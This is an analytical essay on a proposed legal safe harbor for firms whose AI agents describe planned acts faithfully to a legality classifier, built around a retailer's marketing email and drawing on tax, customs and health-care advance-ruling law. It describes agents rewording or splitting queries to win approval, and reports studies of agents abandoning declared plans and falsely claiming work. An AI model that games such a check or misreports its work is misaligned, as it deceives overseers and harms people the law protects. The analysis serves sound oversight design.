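# Safe harbor for AI agents that faithfully describe their plans to a legality classifier

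## Protection for an agent that asks before it acts

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out acts, such as sending email, placing orders or booking freight, for a person or firm called its principal. An agent can break the law while doing an ordinary task. One way to lower that risk is to have the agent send a description of its plan, called a query, to a legality classifier before it acts. The classifier is a model that reads the query and returns a verdict of permitted or forbidden.

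Lawmakers could reward the check with a safe harbor, a rule that shields conduct from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. The main condition here would be that the classifier answered "permitted", in which case nobody could fine or sue the principal over the act. No known law gives AI agents such a safe harbor. An obvious weakness is that the classifier reads a description, while the fine or lawsuit concerns the act. If an agent describes its plan carelessly or selectively, the classifier can correctly approve the description even though the act is illegal.

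### Why have agents check in advance

Law mostly controls conduct after the fact, through lawsuits, fines and prosecutions. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will be enough for AI agents. Unlawful behavior by a deployed agent may be hard or costly to detect, and causation may be hard to prove. A company may lack the assets to pay what it owes, and immunity doctrines protect governments and their officials from many suits. The paper proposes designing agents to obey the law. It defines a law-following AI as one that is loyal to its principal only within the bounds of the law and refuses to act illegally on the principal's behalf.

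Agents do not reliably follow the law by default. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless everyday requests in 600 categories across six areas of EU law, then checked whether their tool calls (the commands through which an agent operates other software) were legal. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Supplying the text of the relevant regulation helped, but did not guarantee compliance. The models date from 2025 and the test did not cover long chains of actions, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current agent breaks the law over a day's work.

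The agent could ask a lawyer instead. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, think it probably should in some situations, but consulting a lawyer on every legal question would make agents far less efficient. A model answers much faster, and models now do well on law school exams. The proceedings note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on such exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. Newer models have since surpassed both. However, exam questions supply the facts, while a model answering an agent's query has only the facts the agent included.

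### What a legality classifier does

Small versions of such a classifier already exist. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), written for Canada and Quebec, describes one that takes a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 with a short explanation. A score of 0.80 or less triggers a series of corrective steps. If the model's output indicates that the information is insufficient, the program records no score. A single general-purpose language model fills every role, with a different prompt for each, and the program contains no hand-written scoring logic.

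Other designs put the check at the moment of action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) places a separate decision model between an agent and its consequential tool calls, and lets a call proceed only if the model's probability clears a threshold. It also runs executable checks on facts held in the tools, so the gate does not depend entirely on the agent's account. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) argues for this separation because trust is circular if the component that proposes an action also certifies it as permissible. The paper treats AI regulation as a reason to keep records and review decisions, but not as evidence that an automated governor can determine legal compliance.

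Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the most ambitious of these plans in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They would register each agent, tie it to an identified legal person, and evaluate its acts as they happen against machine-readable legal instruments, including the legislation and court decisions then in force. They still list residual common law liability as a limit of the design.

A classifier's verdict has no legal force of its own. The workshop proceedings suggest that a law-following agent might judge legality by predicting what a court would do, but the court can rule the other way even when the prediction is excellent. A permissive verdict protects anyone only if a statute grants that protection or a regulator promises to honor the verdict.

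### The retailer's email

Suppose a retailer's agent plans to send a promotional email to 40,000 past customers, 1,200 of whom have opted out of marketing. The agent asks the classifier only whether a shop may email its past customers, and the classifier answers yes.

Suppose too that the applicable law lets a shop send promotions to past customers unless they have opted out, which is roughly the rule under the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. The verdict is then a sound answer to the question. If the agent sends to the whole list, and the mailing is otherwise in order, 38,800 of the messages are lawful and 1,200 are not.

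This can happen without anyone intending it. The opt-out list may be in a database that the agent never opened. Or the agent may have read the list and dropped it from the query because the classifier returned "forbidden" for an earlier wording that mentioned it. The final query is the same in both cases.

Without a safe harbor, the retailer is still liable for the 1,200 unlawful messages, though the classifier's verdict may help show that it took some care. If a safe harbor is based only on the verdict, the retailer is not liable, and the people who opted out lose any remedy that depended on its liability. Such a rule gives principals a reason to have their agents ask the classifier, but also a reason to have them describe their plans vaguely.

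The protection would have to belong to the retailer rather than to its agent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and that AI agents are not persons. At present, an agent has no liability of its own for a safe harbor to shield it from.

### What the existing proposals offer

Advocates of law-following AI have mostly focused on adding duties, not on this kind of protection. For enforcement, O'Keefe and colleagues consider duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents, liability when an agent that is not law-following breaks the law, and tests that an agent must pass before deployment. Such a test concerns the agent's general disposition to obey the law, so it doesn't settle whether a specific planned act, such as a mailing, is legal.

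Legal alignment is the wider research field around this idea. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, define it as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. That can mean using the content of the law as a target for the system's behavior, methods of legal interpretation to guide its reasoning, or legal structures, such as the law of agency, as a model for making it trustworthy. They mention legal knowledge bases, kept current for each jurisdiction, that a system could query while it runs, which would be similar to a legality classifier. But they say the field is not primarily concerned with allocating liability, which they leave to ordinary regulation and tort law.

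Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, asks how the members of a group come to punish the same things. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast answer that they rely on a classification institution, a public source such as a court or a group of elders that labels conduct acceptable or punishable. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) explains the stability of such a source as what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. If everyone else punishes according to the institution's labels, no member can gain by punishing according to a different scheme. The labels therefore have this effect only if the group uses them to coordinate punishment.

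*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes classification institutions that agents can consult as they work. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or digital juries would write and maintain the standards, and software interfaces would return judgments on particular acts in real time. A state might run one where an agent could check whether a valid court order exists. This comes close to a public legality classifier. The proposal attaches no immunity to the answers, but its underlying theory includes something like a safe harbor, because an act labeled "acceptable" goes unpunished when everyone who might punish it defers to the label. The theory is hard to apply to the retailer's case because it attaches the label to conduct and does not deal with an interested party who supplies the only description of that conduct.

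*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) comes nearer to formal protection in a separate proposal for regulatory markets. Governments would license competing private regulators, and a company in good standing with one of them would be in good standing with the government. A company would earn this protection through general compliance with its regulator's requirements, not through approval of any single act.

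The proposal nearest to this safe harbor comes from O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They suggest that the law might treat firms better if they properly use government-approved AI for compliance work, and they sketch weaker and stronger versions of this protection. Regulators might inspect such firms less often. Courts might presume that the firm complied unless the other side proves otherwise. Or a statute might make proper use of the tool conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits. A firm would lose the protection if it gave the tool "incomplete or misleading information" or knowingly manipulated it into a false finding of compliance.

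In this scheme, a firm earns protection by adopting the tool and using it properly, rather than by getting a single query approved. But *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also describes how a firm's compliance AI could send requests for guidance to a regulator's AI, which would reply almost instantly. No human regulator would read the firm's information unless it became relevant to a later dispute. O'Keefe and Frazier do not combine the two ideas, but doing so would produce most of the arrangement discussed here, including its main exception.

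Other AI safe harbors protect model developers. *Liability for misuse of models* describes Dean Ball's proposal for private bodies to certify developers, who would then be exempt from tort liability when other people cause harm by misusing their models. Developers would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would give developers immunity from civil suits if they meet disclosure rules, according to the VentureBeat article *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Neither would help the retailer, who did not build the model.

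*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of reasonable care for individual acts, under which an agent must describe any high-risk act and obtain confirmation before doing it. High-risk acts include those that affect third parties, such as a mailing to 40,000 people. Like a classifier's ruling, this confirmation is only as reliable as the agent's description, though it does not determine whether the act is legal.

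### Advance rulings

The closest human practice is the advance ruling, an authority's written answer to one applicant about how the law applies to a plan the applicant describes. Tax authorities are the best-known source, and the US Internal Revenue Service calls its version a private letter ruling. A company that wants to reorganize, for instance, sets out the steps it intends to take, and the authority replies with the tax consequences. The company can then hold the authority to that reply. Since the authority works largely from the applicant's account, the protection usually depends on whether the account was right and whether the company then did what it had described, though the rules vary between systems. The comparison with a legality classifier is imperfect because an advance ruling comes from the body that would otherwise enforce the law, which can credibly promise to honor it, whereas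 a classifier might belong to anyone. Rulings are also slow and often expensive, which discourages an applicant from trying the same question in fifty different wordings, while an agent could do this quickly with a classifier.

### Three conditions for protection

Carried over to agents, the practice suggests that a permissive verdict should protect the principal only if three things are true:

1. The query was accurate. What it stated was true.
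2. The query was complete. It included every material fact, meaning roughly every fact that could change the verdict.
3. The agent did what it described.

A query that meets all three is a faithful description. The retailer's query meets two of them. It accurately described the recipients as past customers, and the agent then emailed past customers, as it had said it would. But the query was incomplete because it left out the 1,200 people who had opted out. If it had included them, the answer for those people would have been no.

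With slightly different facts, the agent would have failed in a different way. If it had written that no recipient had opted out, the query would have been false. If it had disclosed the 1,200 who had opted out, promised to remove them and then mailed the whole list anyway, the failure would be in its conduct, and examining the query's wording would not reveal it.

Vagueness makes the first and third conditions easier to meet. "A shop may email its past customers" fits almost any mailing the retailer could send, so the description is unlikely to be false and the agent is unlikely to depart from it. Protection then depends mostly on the second condition, which cannot be checked from the query alone because the 1,200 names are in the retailer's records.

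## What makes a description faithful

A query is faithful if it is accurate and complete and the agent's act corresponds to it. Accuracy applies only to the query's statements about the world, such as how many customers have opted out. Statements about what the agent will do fall under correspondence, which allows the act to differ from the description in ways that could not change the classifier's verdict. If a query addresses a matter but gets it wrong, the error counts as inaccuracy, not incompleteness, so the same mistake isn't counted twice.

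Suppose the retailer's agent now takes the 1,200 people off its list and asks about the other 38,800. US law also requires a working way to unsubscribe, and small changes to that part of the mailing each break one condition.

| Condition broken | What the agent writes | What is true or what happens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The email template has a working unsubscribe link | The link in the template is dead |
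| Completeness | Nothing about a link | The template has no link |
| Correspondence | The email template has a working unsubscribe link | This is true, but the agent switches to a shorter template without a link before sending |

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks for the same failures when a company relies on a private letter ruling. Under the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026), an examiner who later reviews the company's tax return must determine whether the company stated the controlling facts accurately and carried out the transaction "substantially as proposed". If the company misstated or omitted controlling facts, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively.

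### Sincerity and diligence

Whether a query is faithful depends on the query, the facts and the act, not on whether the agent believed what it wrote (sincerity) or how carefully it looked for the facts (diligence). If the agent tests the unsubscribe link on a faulty copy of the website and reports that it works, the query may be sincere and diligent but still unfaithful. If the agent assumes without testing that the link works and happens to be right, the query is faithful even though the agent was careless. A query could even be faithful when the agent meant to deceive the classifier, if the agent said that a link worked while wrongly believing it was dead.

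One reason to leave belief out of the definition is that it is hard to establish what an AI system believes, or whether it has beliefs in the sense the law uses. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, cited in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), call AI systems "risky agents without intentions". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that coding agents can be tested without establishing what they believe or whether they meant to mislead. In that study, an agent overclaims if its final report describes work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened.

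Belief and care may still matter when the law decides whether an unfaithful query should cost the principal its protection.

### Hard cases

A query can be literally true but misleading. Suppose the agent writes, correctly, that the shop removes everyone who unsubscribes through its website, but omits that the 1,200 people who opted out by phone are still on the list. The query is incomplete because the phone opt-outs could change the verdict. A separate ban on misleading statements would therefore add little, except where an agent discloses a fact in a place where the classifier is likely to miss it. The IRS addresses this by requiring applicants to include material facts from attached documents in their own analysis, not merely refer to the documents. An agent that disclosed the opt-outs only in row 31,000 of an attached spreadsheet would break an equivalent rule.

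A faithful description gives the classifier the facts, not just a legal label for them. Suppose a retailer's agent asks whether it may send customers a "service notice". The answer is probably yes, because laws on marketing email usually treat a notice about an existing order more leniently than a promotion. But the email may consist of one line about a delivery followed by a coupon, and the classifier is supposed to decide whether that is a service notice. The label does little harm if the query also includes the text of the email, but without the text the query is incomplete. People who ask the IRS for a ruling have to describe the transaction and its business reasons in detail, as well as give their view of the law. An agent could also provide both the facts and its legal view. The line between facts and labels is blurry, since even "customer" has a legal meaning in some statutes. A rough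 test is whether someone with no legal training could check the statement against the retailer's records.

**A fact the agent could have looked up.** If the agent did not open the opt-out database, the query is unfaithful, whether or not the agent had access to it. Limiting completeness to facts within the agent's reach would be more lenient toward principals, but the classifier's verdict would be just as unreliable.

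An agent that has not checked something can at least say so. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up with a simulated client and then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The paper proposes that agents report what their actions established and list the remaining checks separately. The retailer's agent would then write that it found no matches in the March copy of the opt-out list and has not checked for later opt-outs, instead of writing that nobody has opted out. How much this would improve readers' decisions is still untested.

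A safe harbor for agents should judge a description's accuracy at the time of the act, not when the agent asks for a verdict. Otherwise, an agent could collect verdicts early and use them for months. The IRS revokes a ruling retroactively if the facts at the time of the transaction differ materially from those the ruling relied on, or if the controlling facts change partway through a continuing series of acts. Suppose a shop's agent gets a verdict on Monday for a mailing on Friday, and thirty customers opt out in between. Every statement in the query was true on Monday. The change is probably harmless, because the CAN-SPAM Act gives a sender ten business days to process an opt-out. But if the shop relied on the same verdict for weekly mailings, it would soon be mailing people whose ten days had run out.

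An act still corresponds to the query if it departs from the plan only in ways that could not change the verdict. For example, the agent might send the emails at 9:20 instead of 9:00, or one address might turn out not to exist. A rule that demanded an exact match would make nearly every verdict useless. The IRS avoids this with the word "substantially."

### Splitting one plan into several queries

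A shop has $27,000 in cash. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting up deposits to avoid the report is a crime. On three different days the shop's agent asks whether the shop may deposit $9,000 in cash, and each time the classifier answers yes. Each query is accurate, and the agent does what it described. Whether each query is complete depends on what counts as the act. The agent can argue that it left nothing out if the act is a single deposit, but if the act is the plan to bank $27,000 without a report, each query left out the other two deposits and the reason for splitting the cash.

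When several steps belong to one deal, called an integrated transaction, the IRS ordinarily insists on seeing all of them and refuses to rule on only some.

For some corporate deals, such as spin-offs and reorganizations, the IRS has repeatedly changed whether it rules on the whole deal or only part of it, according to its *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026). In 2001, it would generally rule on whether such a deal qualified for special tax treatment only if the deal raised a significant issue, and then it ruled on the entire transaction. A 2009 pilot program let companies ask about part of a spin-off. From 2013, the IRS ruled only on significant issues in these deals, and it ended that practice in 2024. Applicants complained about how long rulings took and asked for the narrower rulings back. *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* restores them for requests made after May 5, 2026.

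Under the new program, a company that asks about one part of a deal cannot hide the rest. Its request must include a narrative description of the transaction that puts the issue in context. The company must also state, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the relevant tax consequences of the whole transaction, assuming the IRS rules as the company wants. The IRS may also rule on other aspects of the deal, including against the company. The IRS must state in the ruling that it expresses no opinion on the overall tax consequences or on any step the ruling does not specifically address.

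An agent could likewise ask about one step, describe the plan it belongs to, and get a verdict that covers only that step. If it got permissive verdicts on three deposits this way, the plan itself would still not have a permissive verdict, even though the agent had described it each time.

It is hard to decide where a plan begins and ends. A company usually knows what deal it is doing before it asks for a ruling, whereas an agent may work out its later steps as it goes. A reasonable starting point is for the agent to describe the whole task the principal assigned, as fully as it can at the time, and to submit a new query if the plan changes in a way that matters. This fails if the principal assigns the three deposits as separate tasks, so queries about related tasks for the same principal would have to be considered together.

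### How accurately agents describe their plans and work

Several groups measured how well agents follow their declared plans in 2026, mostly with coding agents. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then carry it out step by step. They counted a plan as kept if the agent performed all the checkable steps in the declared order. Agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They kept long plans least often. On simulated household tasks, one model kept about half of its plans with four or five steps and none with eight or more. Software that forced the agent to follow its declared structure prevented such departures by design.

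A court would consider many of these departures trivial, since the order in which an agent opened two files rarely matters to it. The measure is also too lenient for legal purposes, because it allows any number of extra actions between the planned steps. An agent that sent the approved mailing and also uploaded the customer list to an advertiser would still count as following its plan.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. When an agent stated a plan, it abandoned 27.7% of the steps on average. This was often harmless, since departures from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, though any summary of dozens of actions must omit most of them. More worryingly, the further an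 agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. If the retailer's agent behaved like this, its report on a mailing would be most likely to match the query when the mailing itself did not.

Smyth and colleagues report false statements separately from omissions. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, all small enough for the model to take in every file at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, which is a failure of accuracy. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap, which is a failure of completeness. It admitted the gap in only the remaining fifth. More capable models were no more candid about incomplete work. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably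 produce the behavior, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would misdescribe a routine mailing.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, agents misrepresented their own actions in 10.3% of the failures and the state of their environment in 3.2%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents err. The second category is closer to the retailer's case, since a database of opt-outs is part of the agent's environment.

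*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that research agents also overstated their results in their write-ups during a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

Most of this evidence concerns reports that agents wrote after working, whereas an agent writes a legality query before acting. None of these agents could win legal protection for its principal with a flattering description, so unfaithful descriptions might be more common under a safe harbor. They might also be less common, because a query about a mailing is much shorter than a report on a day of programming.

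### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose the retailer's marketing manager knows about the 1,200 opt-outs and gives the agent a customer list with the opt-out column deleted. The agent checks everything it has, believes what it writes and gets a permissive verdict. The query is incomplete regardless of who knew about the opt-outs. But if the law excuses honest mistakes, it must specify whose knowledge counts, because if only the agent's does, the retailer can obtain protection by keeping its agent ignorant.

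The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, usually treats a principal as knowing what its agent learns in the course of its work. O'Keefe and colleagues, quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), argue that agency law developed in a way that stops principals from profiting unjustly by pushing the harms of the relationship onto others. A retailer that deletes the column and then claims the safe harbor would be profiting in this way.

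These rules may not apply directly to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent under the common law, though some scholars disagree. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats agency law as a guide to which harms to avoid and does not recommend applying it directly to software. The usual rule also attributes the agent's knowledge to the principal, while the deleted column example requires attributing the principal's knowledge to the agent. A statute creating the safe harbor would have to include its own rule for attributing knowledge.

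When an applicant for an IRS ruling has to disclose whether the same issue appears in its other tax returns, it answers to the best of its own and its representatives' knowledge. If the applicant is a company, an officer must declare that the request contains all the relevant facts. That officer must have personal knowledge of the facts and duties beyond obtaining the ruling, so the company cannot leave the declaration to someone from whom it has withheld the facts. Under an equivalent rule for agents, the retailer could not plead an honest mistake about anything the marketing manager knew.

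Facts can also be scattered among agents without any agent hiding them. For example, one agent takes phone calls and records the opt-outs, another writes the promotion, and a third sends the query. No agent knows both that the mailing is planned and that these people refused it. Such delegation is common, and Smyth and colleagues found that it did not make reports more candid. When they required agents to use subagents (further agents that handle parts of a task), more reviews covered every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

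The simplest rule would treat the principal as knowing everything that any of its agents knew. In a firm with thousands of agents, this would include facts that no one had any reason to connect, and almost no mistake would count as honest. A narrower rule would pool only what the people and agents working on the plan knew and what was in the records such a plan would normally use. For any marketing email, those records would include the opt-out list but might not include a complaint in an unrelated warehouse log.

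### Strict accuracy, reasonable care or good faith

Under a strict rule, a materially unfaithful query ends the protection whatever the reason. This is the easiest rule to apply, since nobody has to work out what the agent knew or how well it searched. It also places the risk of factual mistakes on the principal, who can do the most to keep the records in order. The main objection is that careful firms can lose protection through no fault of their own, as when an outside vendor corrupts a retailer's opt-out database. Firms that expect this may stop asking the classifier at all. But the verdict was an answer about the law, not evidence that the database was correct, and under a strict rule the retailer can still rely on that answer if the classifier got the law wrong.

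A rule of reasonable care would preserve the protection if the agent made a proper effort to find and report the facts. This would give principals a reason to have their agents open the database, without penalizing those whose database is corrupt. But courts would have to decide, case by case, what counts as a proper effort for software that can read 40,000 records in seconds, and a safe harbor is largely meant to avoid such disputes. Ordinary practice would be a poor guide if agents skip files as often as they did in the demanding reviews that Smyth and colleagues set.

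A good-faith standard is less demanding. The principal would keep its protection unless it or its agent knew that the query was false or incomplete. Firms would consult the classifier more readily if honest mistakes carried no penalty, and some illegal plans would be discovered that way. However, even with a sensible rule on whose knowledge counts, firms would be better off if nobody checked whether the query was accurate. The standard also again raises the question of what an AI system believes. The agents that falsely claimed a full review had a record of what they had read in their own transcripts, but it is still unclear whether they "knew" that they had skipped files.

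The IRS holds a company's description of the facts to different standards for different consequences. The officer who signs a request for a ruling declares under penalties of perjury that the request is complete and correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief", so an honest mistake is not perjury. But a misstatement or omission of controlling facts undoes the ruling even if the company was sincere. If the facts were right and the IRS later decides that its ruling was wrong, it generally does not apply the change retroactively, provided that the law has not changed and the company relied on the ruling in good faith and to its detriment.

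That division looks like the best default for AI agents. It holds the principal responsible for the facts and whoever stands behind the verdict responsible for the law, and it requires the difficult inquiry into knowledge only when someone wants to punish the false query itself. The retailer with the corrupted database would be liable for the 1,200 emails, as it would have been without a safe harbor, but would face no extra penalty for misinforming the classifier.

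## Which missing facts end the protection

No query can include everything about a mailing, so a safe harbor needs a materiality test, which is a rule for which omissions end the protection. Suppose the retailer's query left out three facts: the 1,200 opt-outs, the 90 other recipients who had answered earlier promotions by asking for fewer emails, and the shop's change of email provider in May. The opt-outs make part of the mailing illegal, while the change of provider makes no legal difference. The 90 replies are harder to judge because lawyers could disagree about whether "please don't write so often" is a request to opt out.

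### How an omission undoes a US tax ruling

The rules for US letter rulings are in Rev. Proc. 2026-1, the current edition of a procedure that the IRS reissues every year. A company requesting a ruling must state all facts relating to the transaction, attach true copies of the contracts and other relevant documents, and disclose any earlier requests on the same issue. A lawyer or accountant may sign the request for the company, but an officer must sign the declaration under penalties of perjury. Every later change to the request needs its own declaration.

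An agent that sends hundreds of queries a day could not get an officer's signature on each one. An officer might instead sign a standing declaration about the records the agent consults, for example that they include the current opt-out list. That would at least make one person answerable for what the agent can see.

After the transaction, the examiner who audits the company's tax return checks the facts, the company's conduct, whether the return reflects the ruling, and whether the law has changed. An examiner who thinks the IRS should revoke the ruling cannot disregard it and must first refer the matter to the office that issues rulings. If that office finds that the company misstated or omitted controlling facts, even by honest mistake, the revocation is retroactive. The company can ask the IRS to limit the retroactive effect, but its request must address the rule on misstated and omitted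 facts.

A company must disclose all facts relating to the transaction and analyze the material ones, but it loses the ruling only if it leaves out controlling facts, which are presumably those that the answer depended on. Under these rules, a retailer should mention its new email provider, since that is a fact about the mailing, but it would keep its protection if it didn't. It would lose the protection if it left out the opt-outs. Leaving out the 90 replies would matter only if the ruling depended on whether such people had opted out.

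The IRS is also more lenient about missing law than about missing facts. It strongly encourages applicants to point out statutes and court decisions that go against them. An applicant who doesn't may wait longer for an answer, and the IRS may refuse to rule if the applicant ignores a direct request for this information. But the procedure does not list omitting unfavorable law among the grounds for retroactive revocation. The same distinction would suit a legality classifier, which is supposed to supply the law itself. An agent that doesn't mention an unfavorable court decision should keep its protection.

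### When the authority makes the mistake

A company that stated its facts correctly is in a much better position if the IRS later changes its mind. In June 2019 the IRS issued a ruling to an unnamed company about extra investment tax credits that might result from a change in accounting method. The IRS (2026) revoked that ruling in a letter dated February 4, 2026. It said only that it was reconsidering its position, and did not allege any error in the company's facts. The revocation is not retroactive, so the company can still rely on the ruling for the six and a half years before the revocation.

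If the company had omitted controlling facts, the IRS could have applied the revocation to every tax year still open to reassessment. In this case the IRS bore the cost of changing its position, though one letter isn't enough to tell how consistently the agency honors its rulings.

Besides good faith, this protection requires that the ruling concern a proposed transaction, because a company that has already completed its deal did not rely on the ruling when it entered into it. Likewise, an agent that sent the mailing before querying the classifier would not be protected, however faithful its query.

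### How likely the fact must be to change the answer

Article 27 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013* (2013), known as the Union Customs Code, sets a narrow test for most customs decisions. Customs authorities must annul a favorable decision if the information behind it was wrong or incomplete, the holder knew or should have known this, and correct information would have produced a different decision. The annulment normally takes effect from the day the decision did. Under this test, the missing opt-outs, which were in the retailer's own records, would end its protection. The missing 90 replies would end it only if they would have changed the answer.

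However, this test does not apply to the advance rulings that customs authorities give. An importer can ask for a ruling on which tariff category its goods belong to, or which country they count as coming from. Article 34 requires the authorities to annul such a ruling if it is based on inaccurate or incomplete information from the applicant. It sets no condition about what the importer knew or whether accurate and complete information would have changed the ruling. If a rule like this were read literally, the retailer might lose its protection because of the new email provider. A court could avoid that result by holding that an answer is not "based on" incomplete information when the missing fact is irrelevant.

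EU lawmakers did not soften the stricter rule when they recently rewrote the customs code. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps both tests and extends the stricter one to a new kind of ruling on the value of goods. The new code entered into force in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). In *EU customs*, PwC expected it to apply in full twelve months after publication, so the 2013 rules probably still govern.

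English courts put more weight on candor. In the MFK Underwriting case of 1990, Lord Justice Bingham held that a taxpayer who wants to hold the tax authority to an assurance must first have "put all his cards face upwards on the table". The extract in *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn* gives the reason, which is that the authority is as entitled to fair and open dealing as the citizen is. The House of Lords took the same view in 1994 in *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Matrix Securities Ltd*, holding that the authority does not act unfairly if it withdraws a clearance it gave without knowing the relevant circumstances. US courts set a similar condition for defendants who say they relied on a lawyer's advice.

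A case involving the Medical Protection Society, which helps doctors and dentists defend themselves against claims, shows how demanding this standard is. In 1998 the society's accountants wrote to the tax authority, now HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), arguing that the society owed no value added tax on fees it paid to foreign lawyers because the lawyers were really working for its members. The authority agreed. Almost ten years later, HMRC reviewed the society's guidelines for its lawyers and found that the society decided whether to settle, could override the lawyers, and approved their advice before the member heard it. HMRC withdrew the ruling and claimed £5.8 million for the previous three years, as far back as the law allowed.

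In *Medical Protection Society Ltd v HM Revenue & Customs*, the High Court judge, Sales (2009), ruled for HMRC. The accountants had disclosed that members promised to take no steps without the society's consent. But their letter gave the impression that members ran their own cases subject to the society's veto, when in practice the society ran them. HMRC's officials did not have to infer the society's actual role from a mention of formal powers. The judge did not find that anyone had been dishonest, or that the officials would have answered differently in 1998 if they had known. One reason for the ruling was that the omitted facts supported at least an arguable case for taxing the fees, so the society should have disclosed them. Under that test, the retailer should disclose the 90 replies even if they would probably not change the answer.

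US health-care regulators also have the applicant certify the facts that matter most. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services gives advisory opinions on whether an arrangement could lead to sanctions under laws such as the anti-kickback statute, which bans payments meant to generate business for federal health programs. In 2006 it gave the charity Caring Voice Coalition a favorable opinion, Advisory Opinion 06-04. Hall Render's *OIG Rescission of 2006 Advisory Opinion* (2017) explains that the charity helped poor Medicare patients with their premiums and their share of medical costs.

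Some of the charity's money came from companies whose drugs it subsidized. A drug company that could steer such a charity, or see which patients it helped, might use donations to pay people to buy its products. The charity therefore certified that donors would not influence its programs or receive information about individual patients, according to Healthcare Law Insights' *OIG Rescinds Favorable Advisory Opinion for Patient Assistance Charity Caring Voice Coalition* (2017). It also promised not to give donors data that would help them match their donations to the use of their products, according to Kutak Rock (2017).

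Mealey's (2017) reported that OIG later found the charity had given patient-specific data to at least one donor. According to Paster's *OIG Revokes Patient Assistance Program Advisory Opinion Protection*, OIG rescinded the opinion on November 28, 2017, retroactive to April 20, 2006, the day it was issued. OIG said the charity had not fully disclosed all relevant and material facts and had not complied with certifications material to the opinion. For an agent, the equivalent failures would be giving the classifier an incomplete query and acting differently from what the query described.

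The applicant learns in advance from the certifications which facts the answer depends on. If the retailer had certified that no recipient had opted out, it could hardly claim later that the opt-outs seemed unimportant. Certifications help less with facts that nobody thought to ask about, so OIG also needs its general requirement to disclose everything material.

The table gives the likely result if each test applied to the retailer. These are estimates because these authorities have not ruled on agents' queries.

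| Test | 1,200 opt-outs | 90 requests for fewer emails | New email provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax rulings: controlling facts | Protection ends | Ends only if the answer turned on them | Protection survives |
| Most EU customs decisions: the answer would have differed and the holder should have known | Ends | Ends only if they would have changed the answer | Survives |
| EU customs rulings: incomplete information | Ends | Probably ends | Unclear |
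| English tax rulings: full disclosure | Ends | Probably ends | Survives |
| US health-care opinions: relevant and material facts | Ends | Unclear | Survives |

Omitting the opt-outs ends the protection under every test, so the choice of test matters mostly for facts whose legal effect is arguable. A test that asks whether the answer would have differed is the most favorable to applicants, but with human officials it involves a lot of guesswork. In 2008 HMRC told the Medical Protection Society that the society's control over its lawyers was important to HMRC's new position. By then HMRC had £5.8 million at stake, and nobody could go back and ask the official who had answered in 1998 whether that fact would have changed the answer.

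A court could test whether a missing fact mattered by adding it to the original query in neutral wording, submitting the result to the same version of the classifier, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Since the classifier may answer the same query differently each time, the court would need to run both versions perhaps a hundred times each. If the classifier approves the original query 98 times and the corrected one twice, the missing fact clearly mattered. If approvals fall from 98 to 90, the law would have to specify whether that is enough to end the protection.

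The experiment shows what this classifier would have output, which may differ from what the law requires. Suppose a flaw makes the classifier approve the mailing even when the query includes the 1,200 opt-outs. The retailer's omission then made no difference, because a complete query would have led to the same protection. It seems right for an honest retailer to keep that protection, since an agent that disclosed everything would have received the same wrong approval. A retailer that hid the opt-outs on purpose has a much weaker claim to protection.

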